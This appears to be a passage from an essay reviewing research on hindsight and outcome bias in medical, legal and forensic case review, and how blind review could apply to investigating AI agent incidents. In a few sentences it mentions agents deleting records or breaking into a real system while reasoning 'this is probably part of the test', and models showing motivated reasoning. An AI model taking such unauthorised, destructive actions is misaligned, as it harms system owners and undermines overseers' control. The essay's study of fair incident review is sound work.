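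How much this helps is less certain. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find less of it than studies that didn't. Their comparison pooled every kind of remedy, so ineffective warnings could have masked the benefit of a useful exercise. It also compared different studies, and researchers may have tried remedies mainly on tasks where the bias was strong. Still, the finding makes it hard to assume that any remedy of this type would bring a reviewer's judgment close to that of someone who never knew the outcome.

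The format of a case can increase reviewers' hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which some people saw a traffic accident as a computer animation and others as text with a diagram. The animation more than doubled the bias. One likely reason is that a smooth replay makes events feel easy to understand, and viewers mistake that ease for a sign that the outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommend looking at several views of the same events, and removing parts of the data to see whether the interpretation still holds. An incident team that has built a polished replay of an agent's session might do better to give reviewers the plain log first.

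Fixed criteria should help in principle, because set questions leave a reviewer less room to judge by the outcome. Baron and Hershey's studies are a partial test of this. Participants had the exact risk, a scale with a written meaning at each of its main points and an instruction to rate the thinking behind the decision, but the outcome still influenced their ratings. A checklist with narrower questions, such as whether the agent confirmed that the server was in use, might hold up better because the reviewer can find the answer in the log. Broad questions would probably remain vulnerable. In the replication, Aiyer and colleagues asked whether most people would have made the same choice, and participants were more likely to say yes when the operation had succeeded. A criterion based on what a reasonable engineer would do would be open to the same bias.

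Another proposal is to have reviewers rate how foreseeable the harm was before they consider blame, but knowing the outcome may already have distorted that first rating. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. A harmful outcome led people to think the harm had been more probable, and so to see more negligence and assign more blame. The single-case experiments in Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2018) suggest the same thing. If the outcome distorts the probability estimate, asking for that estimate first does not remove the error.

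An estimate written before the event would avoid that distortion, but Baron and Hershey's participants were still biased when they knew the exact risk. Kneer and Skoczeń then tested three ways to weaken the effect, of which some were promising and others failed.

Comparing cases side by side may reduce outcome bias more, as it did in Kneer and Machery's experiments, because it shows reviewers that the cases differ only by luck. Real incidents rarely have a matching case with a different outcome, but a facilitator could write one by changing the ending and ask reviewers to explain any difference between their two grades. Baron and Hershey's early studies showed that including both versions somewhere in a long questionnaire is not enough. Aiyer and colleagues also cite work by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome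 bias.

Scientists rely on preregistration partly because writing a prediction down before the result arrives records what they expected. Yet Hartmut Blank and colleagues, quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, observed in 2026 that preregistration's ability to protect researchers from hindsight had been "taken for granted". A written forecast stops people from misremembering the number they gave, but it may not stop them from feeling that they should have given a higher one.

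### From short stories to full logs

Fischhoff's participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire about a 150-word passage. An investigator may spend weeks on thousands of lines of logs, with colleagues who can object. The extra detail might keep the investigator's judgment closer to what the agent knew. It could also provide more material for an account that makes the outcome look inevitable, as the students' ratings of relevance suggest. We can't tell which effect is larger from experiments with short passages.

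The stakes are also lower in the laboratory, where a student who misjudges a fictional surgeon loses nothing and faces no pressure from an employer, a regulator or an angry customer. Gordon argues that such pressures could strengthen the bias outside the laboratory, although the evidence that people's motives contribute to it is weak. But an investigator who must defend each finding to the engineers involved might be more careful than a student.

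Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise protects people from hindsight bias only in fields that give clear and frequent feedback, such as weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Incident investigators know how a case ended before they start, and they seldom learn whether they judged its foreseeability correctly.

The participants also gave simple ratings of human beings, so the experiments do not show whether people judge a language model's decision in the same way, or whether a bias in a rating would carry over into a long report on causes and repairs. Baron and Hershey gave participants a figure for the decision's risk, but an incident reviewer usually has to estimate it and can therefore make both errors at once.

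Gordon describes a training exercise that comes closer to an investigator's work. Israelis widely regard their country's failure to foresee the attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War as a gross intelligence failure. Trainee intelligence officers receive the reports available before the attack, altered just enough to disguise their origin, and estimate the chance of war. Former members of the intelligence corps told Gordon that trainees fail to predict the war year after year, even though they study its lessons in their training. The account is second-hand and includes no figures, but it shows how an organisation can test whether a disaster was as foreseeable as it now seems, by giving the original evidence to people who don't recognise the case.

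## Experiments with professionals who review cases

Doctors judge one another's work in mortality meetings, complaints and lawsuits, usually knowing what happened to the patient. They therefore resemble incident investigators more closely than the students in most laboratory experiments do. Researchers test doctors with the same method used in the laboratory, writing different endings for a clinical record and randomly assigning each doctor one version.

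### The same care with a different ending

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney started with 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had led to a temporary or permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a plausible permanent injury replaced the temporary one, or the reverse. They divided the cases at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists who did not know the study's purpose. The anaesthesiologists rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

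The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. If the doctors had merely found the invented endings odd, the ratings should have fallen in both cases.

Caplan and colleagues used standardised summaries, so some of this shift could reflect reasonable inferences about details the summaries left out. Such inferences seem unlikely to explain the full change of about 30 points, particularly since doctors could answer that the care was impossible to judge. But every patient in the study came to some harm, so the study only compares less severe harm with more severe harm.

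*Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the St Emlyn's medical blog, describes a 2019 experiment by Banham-Hall and Stevens in which 93 clinicians scored the care in three cases from 1 to 5, as if for a hospital governance meeting. Each patient went home and then either recovered fully or died soon afterwards. Clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. They rated the care of a patient with a headache as adequate if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. In the third case, a patient with chest pain, the outcome had no clear effect on the ratings.

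Senior clinicians were as susceptible to the effect as junior ones. Banham-Hall and Stevens call it hindsight bias, but ratings of care measure outcome bias. They predict that the bias, combined with the legal duty to be candid with families, will lead hospitals to wrongly tell relatives that an error killed a patient.

The study was small and came from a single centre, and all the clinicians read the cases in the same order. St Emlyn's notes that every case received the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. Hiding the outcome would not remove that disagreement, so an organisation would still need several reviewers for each case.

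### Reviewers who never learn the ending

The bypass experiments did not show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Two studies of emergency care can distinguish these effects because they included doctors who read the cases without learning the outcome.

*The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, published in 2011, is the larger.

That study had 587 emergency physicians rate six cases, in which the care ranged from poor to outstanding. Some physicians read the cases without endings, and the rest read them with a mixture of good and bad endings. Compared with no ending, good endings raised ratings more than bad endings lowered them. When the care was middling, the ending moved ratings by about one category, such as from average to good. It made less difference when the care was plainly good or bad.

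In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave four of those cases to 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners. Each doctor read all four, with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome given. They judged whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Doctors who rated the care adequate (good / no / bad ending) | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome (good / no / bad ending) |
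|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | No significant difference | 7% / 7% / 8% |
| Abdominal pain, good | 88% / 84% / 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma, below average | 43% / 31% / 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain, poor | 24% / 8% / 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

In the abdominal pain case, most doctors who were not told the outcome approved of the care. A bad outcome cut that share almost in half, while a good outcome could raise it only slightly because it was already high. In the chest pain case, few doctors approved without knowing the outcome, so a bad outcome made little difference, but a good one tripled the share from 8 to 24 per cent. Good outcomes therefore distort judgment most when the care was poor, which is when leniency is most dangerous. A company that hid outcomes only from reviewers of harmful incidents would not prevent this error.

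In the abdominal pain case, doctors who read the bad ending also rated its probability about twice as high as doctors who read no ending did. The same group of doctors thus showed both hindsight bias and outcome bias, but the results do not establish whether one caused the other.

### What reviewers write

Incident reviews consist mostly of written findings, so it matters whether knowing the outcome changes the findings as well as the scores. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Rotterdam with 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners. Each supervisor read six cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. Three of the cases ended well and three ended badly. In one case, a trainee assumed that a breathless patient had pneumonia and prescribed antibiotics without considering a blood clot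 in the lung. Depending on the version, the patient recovered on the antibiotics or got worse because of a clot.

Supervisors gave trainees an average score of 6.26 out of 10 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same work passed or failed depending on how the patient fared. They then wrote feedback and scored the trainees again without referring to their first scores. The gap did not change, which suggests that having to give reasons does not correct the bias.

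Reviewers also made 31 per cent more critical points when a case ended badly, but gave about the same amount of praise. Yet 97 per cent of all their points concerned the trainee's diagnostic process, and this share was slightly higher after bad endings. An incident report could likewise discuss only an agent's steps and still be harsher because records were deleted. An editor who checked the report for references to the outcome would not detect the problem.

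Van Sassen and colleagues nevertheless argue that withholding the outcome until supervisors have given feedback is neither feasible nor desirable in daily practice. Supervisors criticized more when the outcome was bad, and their criticism tended to be more specific than their praise, so trainees may have had more to learn from it. But trainees whose patients recovered had made the same omission and heard less about it. Every supervisor in the experiment saw an outcome, so we can't tell whether blind supervisors would have written less useful feedback. The researchers suggest separating the score from the written comments. Reviewers could do this by recording the score before they learn the outcome and adding comments both before and after.

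### Finding faults in someone's reasoning

Some reviewers go further and diagnose what was wrong with a person's thinking. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out, from a list, the cognitive biases in the treating doctor's work. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of thinking, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. According to a summary by Zwaan and colleagues on a US government patient-safety site, the participants were members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they presumably had a particular interest in such errors.

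The physicians reported an average of 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis was right. Individual biases were reported between 73 and 125 per cent more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. The physicians' agreement on which biases were present was close to what chance would produce, with scores from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

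Investigators of AI incidents do similar work when they read a model's chain of thought and describe it as biased or reckless. Anthropic, for example, attributed motivated reasoning to its models in a preliminary account of its own incidents. Such a description may well be correct, and a chain of thought gives investigators more evidence than a summary of a doctor's decisions does. But an investigator who knows that an agent broke into a real system may read an ambiguous line, such as "this is probably part of the test", as an excuse, when the same line in a harmless log might seem like a sensible guess.

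Knowing how cases ended could mislead a company about what to fix. Suppose its staff know the endings when they label the reasoning in 100 logs that ended in harm and 100 that did not, and they find twice as many faults in the harmful set. They might conclude that these faults cause harm and train the next model to avoid them. But the physicians produced a ratio of about two to one when only the ending differed. The company could avoid this problem by having staff label the logs before learning the endings. It would also need two people to label each log independently, because even blind labels would be worthless if reviewers agreed no more often than chance.

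### Looking again at an earlier image

Knowing the outcome may also change what a reviewer can see. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) describes the case of a radiologist who judged an elderly man's chest X-ray normal. A later scan showed a mass, the man died, and his family sued. A second radiologist, asked whether the mass had been visible on the first X-ray, could see it, but already knew there was something to find.

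*Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (2016) describes an experiment that recreated this situation. Twelve radiologists looked for lung lesions in 40 chest images, half of them abnormal, knowing only that the patients had had a cough for at least three weeks. Two weeks later they unknowingly read the same images again. This time the researchers told them that every patient had turned out to have a tumour six months later, and in which part of the lung.

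When the radiologists knew where to look, they located 45 per cent of the real lesions on average, up from 35 per cent. The improvement was clearest for the faintest lesions, and there was almost none for the most obvious. But false alarms also increased. In the normal images, the average radiologist marked 7.8 non-existent lesions in the named part of the lung, up from 4.2 the first time.

In *The Effect of Visual Hindsight Bias on Radiologist Perception*, Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020) asked 16 radiologists to sharpen a blurred chest image until they could detect a nodule, a small spot that may be a tumour, and then to blur it again until the nodule disappeared. The blur levels at which the nodule appeared and disappeared differed significantly, and the effect was stronger for faint nodules. Experience made no significant difference.

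Chen and colleagues then told the radiologists about hindsight bias and asked them to counteract it. On the second attempt, the difference was no longer significant. This is a limited exception to the poor record of warnings in other experiments, because the radiologists were repeating a task they had just done and could have compensated by turning the blur control less far. An investigator reading a long case file has no such simple adjustment to make.

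That method has another difficulty, which is that a radiologist who gradually blurs an image may keep reporting a nodule out of reluctance to change an answer. Schill and colleagues tried to exclude this by mixing up the images. They showed 34 radiologists mammograms that each contained either a mass or a calcification, a small deposit of calcium, and asked which it was. Each image appeared at five levels of visual noise, sometimes starting with the clearest version and sometimes with the noisiest.

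At the heaviest noise, the radiologists' accuracy score was 0.60 when they had already seen the clear version and 0.55 when they had not, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference is small, and seeing the clear version first gave no overall advantage across the five noise levels. Still, the radiologists had become better at telling the two abnormalities apart, not just more willing to report one. An expert who says that a tumour was visible all along may be honestly describing what they now see.

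These X-ray results apply to AI incidents only by analogy. A closer comparison to an agent's log is the cardiotocograph, a continuous record of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions that doctors and midwives interpret. In *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography*, Reif and Schott (2016) had 123 professionals at seven university hospitals in five European countries assess 42 tracings, first without knowing the baby's outcome and later knowing it. According to *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography*, hindsight made the assessments more pessimistic. An investigator who searches an agent's log for warnings after a deletion may similarly find both faint but real ones and imaginary ones.

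### Judgments that hardly changed

Outcomes have had much less effect on some judgments. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* describes surveys in which Arthur Hartz and colleagues asked Iowa doctors about malpractice cases where a physician had missed a diagnosis or failed to refer a patient to a specialist. The surveys included three closed cases and three altered versions of two of them. Changing the patient's outcome barely affected the share of doctors who would have made a referral, while changing the symptoms affected it substantially.

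Relias Media also describes a patient who died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms. Most of the doctors thought the physician had acted adequately. In another case, a young woman survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis, and 80 per cent thought her care was inadequate. The two cases differed in far more than their outcomes, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than the altered versions do, but it shows that reviewers do not always condemn the care when a patient dies.

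The doctors in these surveys had also read key quotations from the medical experts on both sides, which may have reduced the influence of the outcome by giving them reasons both to defend and to criticise the physician. Three altered versions of two cases are a narrow basis for concluding that outcomes don't affect referral judgments.

For *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (2022), a small British study, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues led doctors in group discussions of a case based on a published homicide investigation. The doctors first discussed the patient's risk and treatment without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the patient had died by suicide, killed someone, or been involved in no adverse incident.

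After learning the outcome, the doctors kept to the treatment plans they had already preferred, but their view of the case changed. Those who learned of a homicide pointed to passages about danger to others that they had previously passed over. Those who learned that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan. The results are preliminary and come from only ten doctors. They suggest that reviewers who record a judgment before learning the outcome may keep their recommendation while still reinterpreting the case.

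The experiment closest to an incident investigation also found modest effects. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The participants were members of the public, healthcare staff, and experts in patient safety or investigation. Each person saw one incident that ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death.

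| Judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible the staff were | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| How important it was to investigate | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

The outcome had no apparent effect on judgements of avoidability and only a small effect on judgements of responsibility. It had more influence on whether people thought an investigation was important, which would lead an organisation to neglect near misses before any reviewer saw them. It also affected whether people recommended punishment. About 15 per cent of the experts chose at least one punitive recommendation after little or no harm, compared with 24 per cent after a death. There were only 41 experts, so this was a rise from six people to ten, but the share among healthcare staff also rose, from 13 to 25 per cent.

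Participants received a finished list of contributing factors, whereas real investigators have to work out what went wrong and decide which factors to list. Lea and colleagues argue that small biases could accumulate over the many decisions in an investigation, although their experiment did not follow one from start to finish.

### Why the effect varies

Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation for the differences. Endings influenced American emergency physicians most when the care was of middling quality, and radiologists most when the lesion was faint. They had no effect in the Dutch headache case, where the care was excellent. Plaum and colleagues suggest another possible reason for that result: the bad outcome was rare, and doctors recognised this whichever ending they read.

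Ambiguity does not fully explain when the ending of a case affects its ratings. The Dutch chest pain case was meant to show plainly poor care, but a good ending still improved its ratings. In the British chest pain case, clinicians' scores spanned the whole scale, which suggests that the quality of care was open to dispute, yet the ending had no clear effect. The medical complaint doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since the headache case showed an effect in Britain and none in the Netherlands, while the reverse was true of chest pain.

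The form of the question may also matter. Doctors asked whether they would have referred a patient can answer from their own practice, whereas doctors asked whether care was adequate have to make an overall judgment. The discussion groups are consistent with this explanation, because the doctors' plans changed little while their appraisals changed. But in the bypass experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, the outcome changed even people's answers about whether most others would have made the same choice. The stable avoidability rating is not strong support either, since it was close to the top of the scale after every ending. Most of these studies changed the case and the question together, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

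Some of the six pairs in which Caplan and colleagues found no significant difference may also have had real effects that the study missed by chance. Splitting 93 clinicians between two endings left about 46 for each version of a case, few enough to miss a moderate effect.

Seniority did not reduce the bias in the British or Dutch studies, so a company cannot rely on experienced reviewers to avoid it. The company might save effort by hiding outcomes only in ambiguous cases, where the bias seems strongest. But the person who selects those cases should not know the outcomes either, because a bad outcome can make an ambiguous case look clear.

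## Reviews carried out with the outcome withheld

Researchers have rewritten or removed the endings of medical cases to measure how much the endings affect judgments. Hospitals, courts, crime laboratories and scientific journals have also withheld information from working reviewers, hoping to improve their judgments. These institutions differ in what they withhold and for how long.

| Practice | What the reviewers don't know | Who does know | When the reviewers find out |
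|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital conference that presents a case in time order | How the patient fared | The organisers | Later in the same session |
| Blind rereading of a scan | The later diagnosis, and any lawsuit | Whoever sends the scan | After the reading, or never |
| Staged disclosure in forensic science | The suspect's sample and other details of the case | Colleagues or the police | After recording their first findings |
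| Blind committee in a clinical trial | Which treatment the patient had | The trial's staff | After the committee has decided |
| Registered Report | The study's results | Nobody, because the study has not begun | After the journal has accepted the plan |
| Results-free review | The study's results | The study's authors | After a provisional decision |

### Hospital conferences on deaths and complications

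At a morbidity and mortality conference, the doctors in a hospital department discuss patients who died or suffered complications. The practice goes back to Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who publicly recorded individual surgeons' results on cards in the early twentieth century, despite intense opposition. The conferences have been a compulsory part of specialist training in the United States since 1983, according to *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* (Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues, 2020).

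Most morbidity and mortality conferences are not blind, and the audience usually knows from the start that something went wrong, because many cases come to a department's attention that way. In *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015) surveyed American training programmes in emergency medicine and received 151 usable responses. In 49 per cent of programmes, the main criterion for choosing a case was that it contained an error, whatever happened to the patient. In 28 per cent, it was the severity of the outcome. But 64 per cent regularly searched deaths in the department for cases, and 55 per cent searched return visits. Even a committee that ignores outcomes when it chooses a case may therefore be choosing among cases that were found because of their outcomes.

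Some departments withhold the treating doctors' names but not the outcomes. Ten per cent of the programmes kept the doctors completely anonymous during the presentation, and another 21 per cent kept them partly anonymous. This may spare trainees some humiliation. Aaronson and colleagues disagreed about anonymity. Three thought it would support a culture of safety, while the fourth thought that naming doctors in a supportive setting could help them develop.

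De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023) report in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* that, after a century of these conferences, there is still no definitive evidence that they achieve their educational or safety aims. Too many things affect a hospital's complication rate for researchers to isolate the effect of a conference, and departments run their conferences very differently. Follow-up is often weak too. Fewer than half of the programmes in the American survey had a formal process for acting on the system problems they identified. Without a good measure of how well the ordinary conference works, it is hard to know how much a blind one would improve on it.

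Since a reorganisation in 2016, the weekly meetings of surgeons at Leiden University Medical Center, where de Vos and colleagues work, have covered every patient discharged in the previous week and those due for admission in the next. The surgeons still know the outcomes, but they no longer see only the failures. De Vos and colleagues think the format gives staff a truer idea of how often things go well, though this is their impression, not a measurement.

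A large English study suggests that reviewers who know the outcome are not always harsher when a patient has died. In *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013), 40 physicians reviewed the notes of 1,566 patients with heart failure or chronic lung disease. They scored admission, initial management and later management separately, then scored the care overall, and explained each score in writing. They judged that care fell short of good practice for 18 per cent of the patients who died and 20 per cent of those who survived. The overall scores of the two groups did not differ significantly.

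Scoring each phase separately may have helped, because it made the reviewers consider the admission apart from the death. But the study did not compare this method with a less structured one. The patients who died were also different people from those who survived, and a death from heart failure may not surprise a physician enough to suggest a mistake.

### Presenting a case in the order it happened

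A conference can withhold the outcome for part of the session. In the format that Chathampally and colleagues recommend, the presenter gives the audience only the information that the treating staff had at each point, and pauses at a critical moment for a vote. For example, the audience might learn that a patient with continuous seizures has low blood sodium, and choose the next step from a list. The presenter reveals the outcome only after the vote, and the audience then discusses the case and classifies the error.

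These votes record what other doctors would have chosen without knowing the outcome, and ordinary conferences have no such record. If 70 of 100 doctors choose the same treatment as the treating doctor, and the audience then learns that the patient died, it will be harder for them to call that choice careless. Chathampally and colleagues hope that reliving the case will create empathy and discourage people from assuming they would have avoided the mistake. However, their evidence for voting concerns attention and learning, and they cite no test of whether voting reduces hindsight bias.

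The blinding is also incomplete. People who attend a conference about errors will expect an error, and may spend the presentation looking for it. The organisers know the outcome when they decide which facts to include and where to pause. If they pause just before a fatal prescription, the audience learns that the prescription matters.

The timing of the classification causes another difficulty. Under the recommended format, the audience classifies the error by type and by harm after learning the outcome. Classifying the harm requires knowing the outcome, since an error with no discernible effect counts as a near miss. But the audience could classify the type of error, such as a failure to gather information or a failure to interpret it, before hearing how the patient fared.

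Massachusetts General Hospital introduced the clinicopathological conference in 1910. A physician who had not seen the patient's case before and did not know the diagnosis reasoned through the case aloud in front of colleagues. Hospitals now use the format less, partly because it put the speaker under pressure to reach the correct diagnosis. A blind reviewer may also end up trying to guess the outcome instead of judging the decisions.

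### A disputed scan among ordinary ones

Medical images are easier to review blind than most records, because a radiologist can look at the same image the original doctor saw. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, used blind review to test the expert evidence in an American malpractice case. A radiologist had read a CT scan, a detailed X-ray image of the inside of the body, of a patient with major trauma. Four expert witnesses for the patient later identified three findings the radiologist had not reported. The parties settled the case.

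The researchers put the disputed scan in a set of six to imitate a typical emergency workload. The other five were one scan from a similar trauma patient who had not sued, three chosen at random from an emergency department, and one control. The researchers sent the set to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit or the patients' outcomes. Each radiologist received $100, according to Spokane Journal of Business' *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases*, so the fees totaled $3,100.

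None of the 31 reported the expert witnesses' first finding, a fracture high in the spine. Nineteen reported the second, a fracture lower down. The third, a one-millimetre widening of the joints at the level of the lower fracture, was central to the lawsuit, and none of the 31 reported it.

The other scans made the disputed scan less conspicuous and showed that the radiologists were reading carefully. All 31 identified the findings in the control scan, and 30 identified those in the other trauma case. Without those results, a critic could say that the radiologists had missed the spinal injuries through lack of effort.

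Semelka and colleagues concluded that blinded radiologists may offer a more objective way to judge whether care met the accepted standard. Their result supports this for the joint widening, because a radiologist can hardly be negligent for missing something that 31 others also missed. But most of the blinded readers found the lower fracture, so blind review can also support a criticism of the original radiologist.

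The study can't show that hindsight caused the disagreement. The expert witnesses differed from the blind radiologists in at least two ways, since they knew about the injury and one side in the dispute was paying them. They may also have been right. Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice* points out that they might have been skilled enough to see a subtle injury, or might have noticed it only because later scans had revealed it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed another group of radiologists who knew the outcome but had no connection to either side. The researchers also studied only one disputed scan.

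### Blind experts in court

Some lawyers already use blind readings. MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* describes a method in which somebody disguises the disputed scan as a routine current one and slips it into an expert's normal work. The association considers blinding experts impractical in most other malpractice cases because of the nature of medical records. A scan is a single item that dates from the time of the decision, whereas a patient's notes often continue after the decision and refer to later events.

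In Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong*, a law firm that represents patients recommends a staged blind review. The expert reads the images first, then receives the clinical history and judges whether the original report expressed enough uncertainty and guided treatment properly. One attraction for the firm is tactical, because a witness who can say "I reached this conclusion before I knew what happened" has a strong answer to an accusation of hindsight bias.

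MPL Association cites an experiment by Robertson and Yokum in which jurors found blinded experts significantly more credible than others. That credibility would give lawyers a reason to misuse the method. A lawyer could send a scan to five blinded experts, find that only one sees an injury, and call that one as a witness. Each reading would be blind, but the jury would hear only the one the lawyer chose after seeing the results. The remedy is to disclose every reading, as Semelka and colleagues did.

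Other proposals control the order of the questions instead of hiding the outcome. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* (Rakha, Shaaban and colleagues, 2026) addresses disputes over how a pathologist interpreted a tissue sample. An expert would first decide whether the diagnosis fell within the range that competent pathologists could have reached with the same information. The expert would consider whether the diagnosis harmed the patient only if it fell outside that range. This formally keeps the size of the harm out of the first question, but an expert who already knows about the harm may still think of it while answering.

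### Cancers that screening did not find

Breast-screening programmes have compared blind and informed review more systematically than the courts have. Some women develop cancer after a clear result and before their next appointment. Radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms from these "interval cancers" to see whether a colleague missed something or the tumour was not yet visible.

*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) describes three ways to review the earlier mammograms of women who were later found to have cancer. In a blind review, these mammograms are mixed with others, and the reviewer doesn't know which women later had cancer. In a semi-informed review, the reviewer knows that every woman had cancer but not where it was. In an informed review, the reviewer also knows where it was. The paper cites a pilot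 study in which informed reviewers classified some of the mammograms as abnormal more often than colleagues who read them in their routine work.

Full blinding takes some organisation. *A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of 92 women with interval cancers as part of their daily screening workload. A separate informed review then sorted nearly all of the cases into categories such as "screening error". Many programmes blind their reviewers only partially. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a review in which two radiologists looked at each screening image before the later diagnostic one. This order hid the tumour's location from them at first, but they knew that every woman in the set had developed cancer.

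*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), a Norwegian study, shows why a blind review needs cases that ended well. Five radiologists from outside the programme read 239 old screening examinations without knowing what had happened to the women. They scored each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious). The researchers counted an examination as flagged if at least two radiologists gave it a 2 (probably benign) or higher. The same five then held an informed review of the women who had developed cancer, with access to the later images and laboratory results.

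| What happened to the woman | Examinations | Flagged in the blind review | Judged missed in the informed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer between screenings | 19 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 91 | 42.9% | 18.7% |
| Clear result at the next screening | 90 | 47.8% | Not reviewed |
| False alarm at the original screening | 39 | 89.7% | Not reviewed |

The blind readers flagged 43 per cent of the 91 examinations in the second row, but they flagged an even larger share of the women whose next screening was clear. Had they read only the 91, a programme might have concluded that its staff had missed 43 per cent of those cancers. The comparison is rough, because a mark at the exact site of a later tumour means more than a mark somewhere on a healthy breast, but it shows that a large part of the 43 per cent reflects how readily these readers flagged anything.

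The mix of cases may have made the reviewers more suspicious. Nearly half of the examinations came from women who developed cancer, compared with around one in a hundred or fewer in ordinary screening. The Dutch study avoided this problem by adding old cases to the daily workload.

The informed review was more lenient than the blind one, contrary to what research on hindsight would suggest, but the two used different standards. The informed panel called a cancer missed only if the signs were obvious, and it did not look again at the 53 examinations that none of the five had flagged. The blind readers also differed widely from one another. Among the 91 women whose cancer appeared at the next screening, one radiologist flagged 16 and another flagged 45, so the two would have judged the programme very differently had each reviewed it alone.

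### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic examiners can't avoid biasing information entirely, because comparing a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's means eventually looking at the suspect's. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general criticised the examiners for circular reasoning, because after seeing Mayfield's print they found features in the blurred print that resembled it. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI's laboratory then placed more emphasis on a linear approach, in which examiners analyse the evidence before they examine the suspect's sample.

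*Context management toolbox*, a 2015 letter to a forensic science journal, described a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first sees only the print from the scene, marks its features, and records a conclusion and a level of confidence in it. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. The examiner may still revise the first analysis, but the procedure limits which changes are allowed, making it harder to reinterpret the evidence to fit the suspect.

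A later version covers information of every kind. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should receive only information relevant to their task, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing. A pathologist would examine the body before learning anything else about the death. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same idea to detectives, who should watch camera footage before they read eyewitness accounts. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet to help laboratories decide the order.

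Somebody has to control what each examiner learns. Some laboratories appoint a case manager, who knows everything about the case and gives each examiner only the information the task requires. Alternatively, a second examiner can repeat the key judgments without knowing what the first one decided.

Good evidence shows that context can change forensic conclusions. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave five experienced examiners pairs of fingerprints that they themselves had declared a match in real cases years earlier. The researchers told them the prints were from the Mayfield error, and four of the five changed their conclusion. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing the influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

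This evidence shows that context can sway examiners, which gives laboratories a reason to withhold it, but it doesn't measure how many errors staged disclosure prevents. In forensic psychology, where experts assess people instead of prints, *Bias is persistent* describes research on reducing bias as still at an early stage. It also cites a meta-analysis of more than 8,000 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it. Warnings about hindsight bias have been similarly ineffective.

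*Cognitive Bias and Blindness* surveyed 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries and found that fewer than half supported blind testing. Most believed they were immune to bias or could overcome it by willpower, and many saw bias in other examiners but not in themselves.

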